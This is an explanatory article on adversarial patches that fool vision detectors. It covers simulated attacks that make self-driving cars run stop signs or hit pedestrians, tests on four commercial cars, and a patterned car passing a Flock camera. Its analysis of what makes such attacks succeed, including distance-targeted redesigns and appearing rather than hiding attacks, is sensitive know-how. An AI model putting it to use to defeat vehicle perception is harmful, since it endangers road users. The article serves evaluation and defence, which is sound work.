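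None of the attacks made the car cross the stop line, even though they hid the sign from the detectors about 45% of the time on average. They worked best when the sign was far away, and the detector found it before the car had to brake. At 30 miles per hour, the car needs about 15 metres to stop. Between 15 and 20 metres, YOLOv3 still found one of the patched signs in 90.4% of frames, so the tracker picked up the sign in time for the car to stop.

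The average success rates were also misleading. YOLOv2's average was 71.2% over the nine distance ranges, but in five of them, all beyond 20 metres, it did not detect a plain stop sign either. Between 10 and 20 metres, it detected the patched sign slightly more often than the plain one.

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to work at the distances that determine whether the car stops. The table gives the share of runs in which the car crossed the line, excluding speeds at which it did not reliably stop even for a plain sign.

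| Detector | Speed | Original attack | Redesigned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
| YOLOv3 | 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
| YOLOv3 | 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
| YOLOv5 | 25 mph | 0% | 10% |
| YOLOv5 | 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
| YOLOv5 | 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

The average rose from zero to about 70%. The earlier attacks therefore failed largely because of how researchers had designed them, and a car's tracker and planner do not reliably protect it. The redesigned attacks required white-box access to the detector, though.

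Even the original attacks were not always harmless. When the researchers changed the tracker and brake settings, the original attack on YOLOv5 at 35 miles per hour succeeded in 18% of runs on average. All of these successes came with gentle braking. A car travelling at speed v and slowing at a constant rate a needs a distance of

d = v² / (2a)

to stop. At 35 miles per hour, or 15.6 metres per second, it needs about 20 metres if it brakes at 6 metres per second squared and about 36 metres if it brakes at 3.4. With gentle braking the detector has to find the sign earlier, at distances where the patch works better. The car then ran the sign in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with Autoware's. With hard braking it never did.

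Pedestrians were at greater risk than the stop-sign results suggest. The simulated car hit the pedestrian in an average of 47% of runs with the original adversarial T-shirt method, and 82% with a redesigned pattern. For the original method, the rate rose from 7% at 25 miles per hour to 80% at 35 miles per hour. These figures probably overstate the danger of a real shirt, because the researchers added the patterns to their videos digitally. The researchers also give no collision rate for a pedestrian in ordinary clothes, so the pattern may not have caused all of the collisions.

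### Four commercial cars

Simulations use published detectors, and those in commercial cars may behave differently. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs consistently fooled a commercial car's sign recognition in real driving. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024, published at a security conference in 2025), Wang, Xie and colleagues tested four cars, all 2023 or 2024 models. They list five candidates (a Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) but do not reveal which four they tested.

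They chose the same three attack methods as in the simulator study, because each had already worked on detectors it was not made for. They optimised each attack once against YOLOv5 and once against Faster R-CNN, which gave six patched versions of every sign. They drove each car towards each version three times on the roof of a car park, at 5 miles per hour (8 kilometres per hour). An attack succeeded if the car's display did not show the sign when the driver needed it.

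| Car | Sign | Attacks that hid the sign | Car stores a sign it has seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stop | 0 of 6 | No |
| 2 | Stop | 2 of 6 | Yes |
| 2 | 25 mph limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| 3 | 25 mph limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| 4 | 25 mph limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |

The two successful attacks worked in all three runs, and the other 28 combinations failed in all three. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% that the original papers reported for detectors the attacks were not made for. With only three runs per combination, an attack that works 30% of the time would still fail in every run about a third of the time.

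The last column of the table comes from a separate test. The researchers showed a stationary car a sign for one to three seconds, took it away, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still displayed the sign correctly. Unlike an ordinary tracker, these systems keep a sign in memory until the car has passed its position, however long that takes.

### What a stored sign changes

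If a car stores every sign it detects, a hiding attack has to succeed throughout the approach, while an appearing attack has to succeed only once. Wang and colleagues divide the approach into m stretches, each just long enough for the system to detect and store a sign. With f₁ to fₘ as the attack's success rates in these stretches, the chances of fooling the whole system are

hiding: f₁ · f₂ · … · fₘ

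appearing: 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − fₘ)

If attacks succeed 50% of the time in each of five stretches, a hiding attack fools the system 3% of the time and an appearing attack 97% of the time.

The researchers applied these formulas to printed stop signs and six detectors that the attacks were not made for. The average success rate of the hiding attacks fell from 39.1% to 12.6%. An appearing attack from *Seeing isn't Believing* had an estimated success rate of 64.2%, compared with 12.4% for the hiding attack from the same paper. The researchers did not test appearing attacks on the four cars.

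The formulas treat the stretches as independent, but a patch that works in one stretch will often work in the next. Hiding attacks therefore probably succeed more often than the formula predicts.

Sign storage also explains less of the result on real cars than the researchers suggest. All six attacks failed on Car 1, which does not store signs, and the only car the attacks fooled was Car 2, which does. Poor transfer to unknown detectors could account for most of the failures even if storing signs had no effect.

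The low test speed may have helped the cars too. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 miles per hour, but less than 4 seconds at 30. If the system needs one second to store a sign, it has about 22 chances to do so at the lower speed and 4 at the higher one. An attack that succeeds 80% of the time in each one-second period would hide the sign from the whole system in 0.8²² = 0.7% of slow approaches and 0.8⁴ = 41% of fast ones.

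This memory makes hiding attacks easier for a patch defence to handle, because the defence only has to reveal the sign once, so one that is too slow to check every frame might be good enough. Against appearing attacks, the defence would have to remove the false sign every time, because one miss could leave the sign on the display until the car had passed it.

### A patterned Toyota and a Flock camera

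Flock Safety, an American company, sells roadside cameras whose software logs passing vehicles by licence plate, make, colour and other features. More than 5,000 American communities use them, according to Centrum.cz's *Vzor vytištěný na fólii ošálí AI v dopravních kamerách*, a Czech article that cites the company's own material.

Bill Swearingen, a cybersecurity professional, runs a project called noRecognition that generates patterns meant to defeat such software. Its first public test was on 7 August 2026, during the Def Con security conference in Las Vegas. Swearingen and Donut Media covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris in one of the patterns and had it driven past a Flock camera. According to Assodigitale's *A Def Con un pattern inganna le telecamere Flock*, the project reports that the camera recorded the car but raised no alert. Swearingen told TechCrunch, "We proved it was effective," as TechSpot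 reports.

The public evidence for this is one test on one camera. When Centrum.cz covered the test, the project had not released the raw logs or a full video, and no independent group had checked the result. Assodigitale notes that the camera's alert logs, which could show whether the software missed the car, are not public.

A missed car could also be an ordinary error. Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* mentions that Roseville, California, found its Flock cameras read plates correctly only 29% of the time. Reading a plate is harder than noticing a car, so this figure does not measure how often the cameras would miss the Yaris. But it shows that the cameras can make frequent mistakes, so a convincing test would need many passes with and without the pattern.

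### The project's digital scores

The project has also published results from 31.7 million digital tests on eleven computer vision models. These tests simulate the printing and filming, and the attacker has full access to each model. The best result on a detector taken from a real camera was 148 misses in 240 cases (61.7%). The project reports 90% for YOLOv5.

These scores are weak evidence about the Yaris. hamradio.my's *DarkCogswell* (2026), an article on an amateur radio site, says the 148 misses came from testing simulated clothing against a person detector. It lists the eleven models as person detectors, face detectors and face recognition systems, whereas Assodigitale's list includes Flock's plate readers. If hamradio.my is right, the digital tests did not cover vehicles.

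Even taken at face value, a miss rate of 61.7% would not reliably hide anyone from a camera. The detector still found the person in 92 of the 240 cases. As with the adversarial T-shirt, a system that needs only one detection has many frames in which to make it.

No single pattern defeats all eleven models. In Fast Company's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?*, Swearingen says that each model can be beaten separately and that the search is now for one pattern that works on many. Poor transfer between models also limited the printed patches of 2018 to 2020. Someone walking through a city passes cameras from different makers and usually can't know which detector each one runs.

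Swearingen keeps the strongest patterns off the internet so that camera operators cannot train their models on them. This is sensible, since retraining on new patches helped several defences in Zheng and colleagues' benchmark, but it also prevents independent researchers from testing them.

### What makers disclose about defences

Public evidence does not show which products, if any, contain a dedicated patch defence. Commercial sign-recognition systems are closed, so Wang, Xie and colleagues could only observe what each car displayed. A car that displayed a patched sign correctly might have a patch filter, a detector trained on attacked pictures, or just a detector that differs from the ones the attacks were made for.

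The only protective feature the researchers identified was the storing of signs, which probably exists because a driver needs to know about a stop sign until the car reaches it, even if a lorry briefly blocks the camera's view. They reported their results to the makers of all four cars, but the paper does not say whether the maker of car 2 changed anything. It also does not give the detectors, confidence thresholds or training data for any of the four systems.

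*השיטה שהופכת אנשים ל"בלתי נראים" למצלמות מעקב*, an article on the Israeli news site Srugim, predicts that companies will retrain their surveillance camera models on adversarial patterns, but says that updating the millions of cameras already installed would be complicated and expensive. A defence that works in a laboratory could therefore take years to reach those cameras.

### Privacy and public safety

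The case for stopping attacks on driving systems is simple, because hiding a stop sign or pedestrian from the detector can lead to a death, but people disagree about whether evading surveillance is a threat or a right.

Swearingen regards privacy as a fundamental right and wants people to be able to choose not to be tracked. According to Srugim, Swearingen stayed away from a protest in 2025, fearing that cameras would identify the protesters. In Startland News' *No Recognition* (2026), Swearingen accepts that cameras can help when a crime happens, but objects to the identity tracking added to them and to private companies selling the data without a warrant. People wearing the patterns would still appear on video, and viewers could recognise them.

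People outside security research also oppose the cameras. *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (Anderson, 2026) describes a man in Crystal, Minnesota, who stands by a busy street a few times a week and blocks a Flock camera's view with a sign on a long pole.

Srugim also points out that the same patterns could help criminals or hostile groups avoid identification at sensitive sites. A police force that relies on automatic alerts would not know that it had missed a car. Officers could still find the car by watching the recording, but only if they had another reason to look.

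Both arguments depend on the patterns working. In *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) worries that such clothing is mostly "security theater" and sees no reason to trust it without serious testing. People who wrongly believe that a shirt hides them might take risks they would otherwise avoid.

Clothing that worked on many detectors could endanger someone who wore it to avoid surveillance, because cars also use detectors to find people crossing the road. In Wang, Luo and colleagues' simulations, a shirt pattern designed to hide its wearer often led to a collision.
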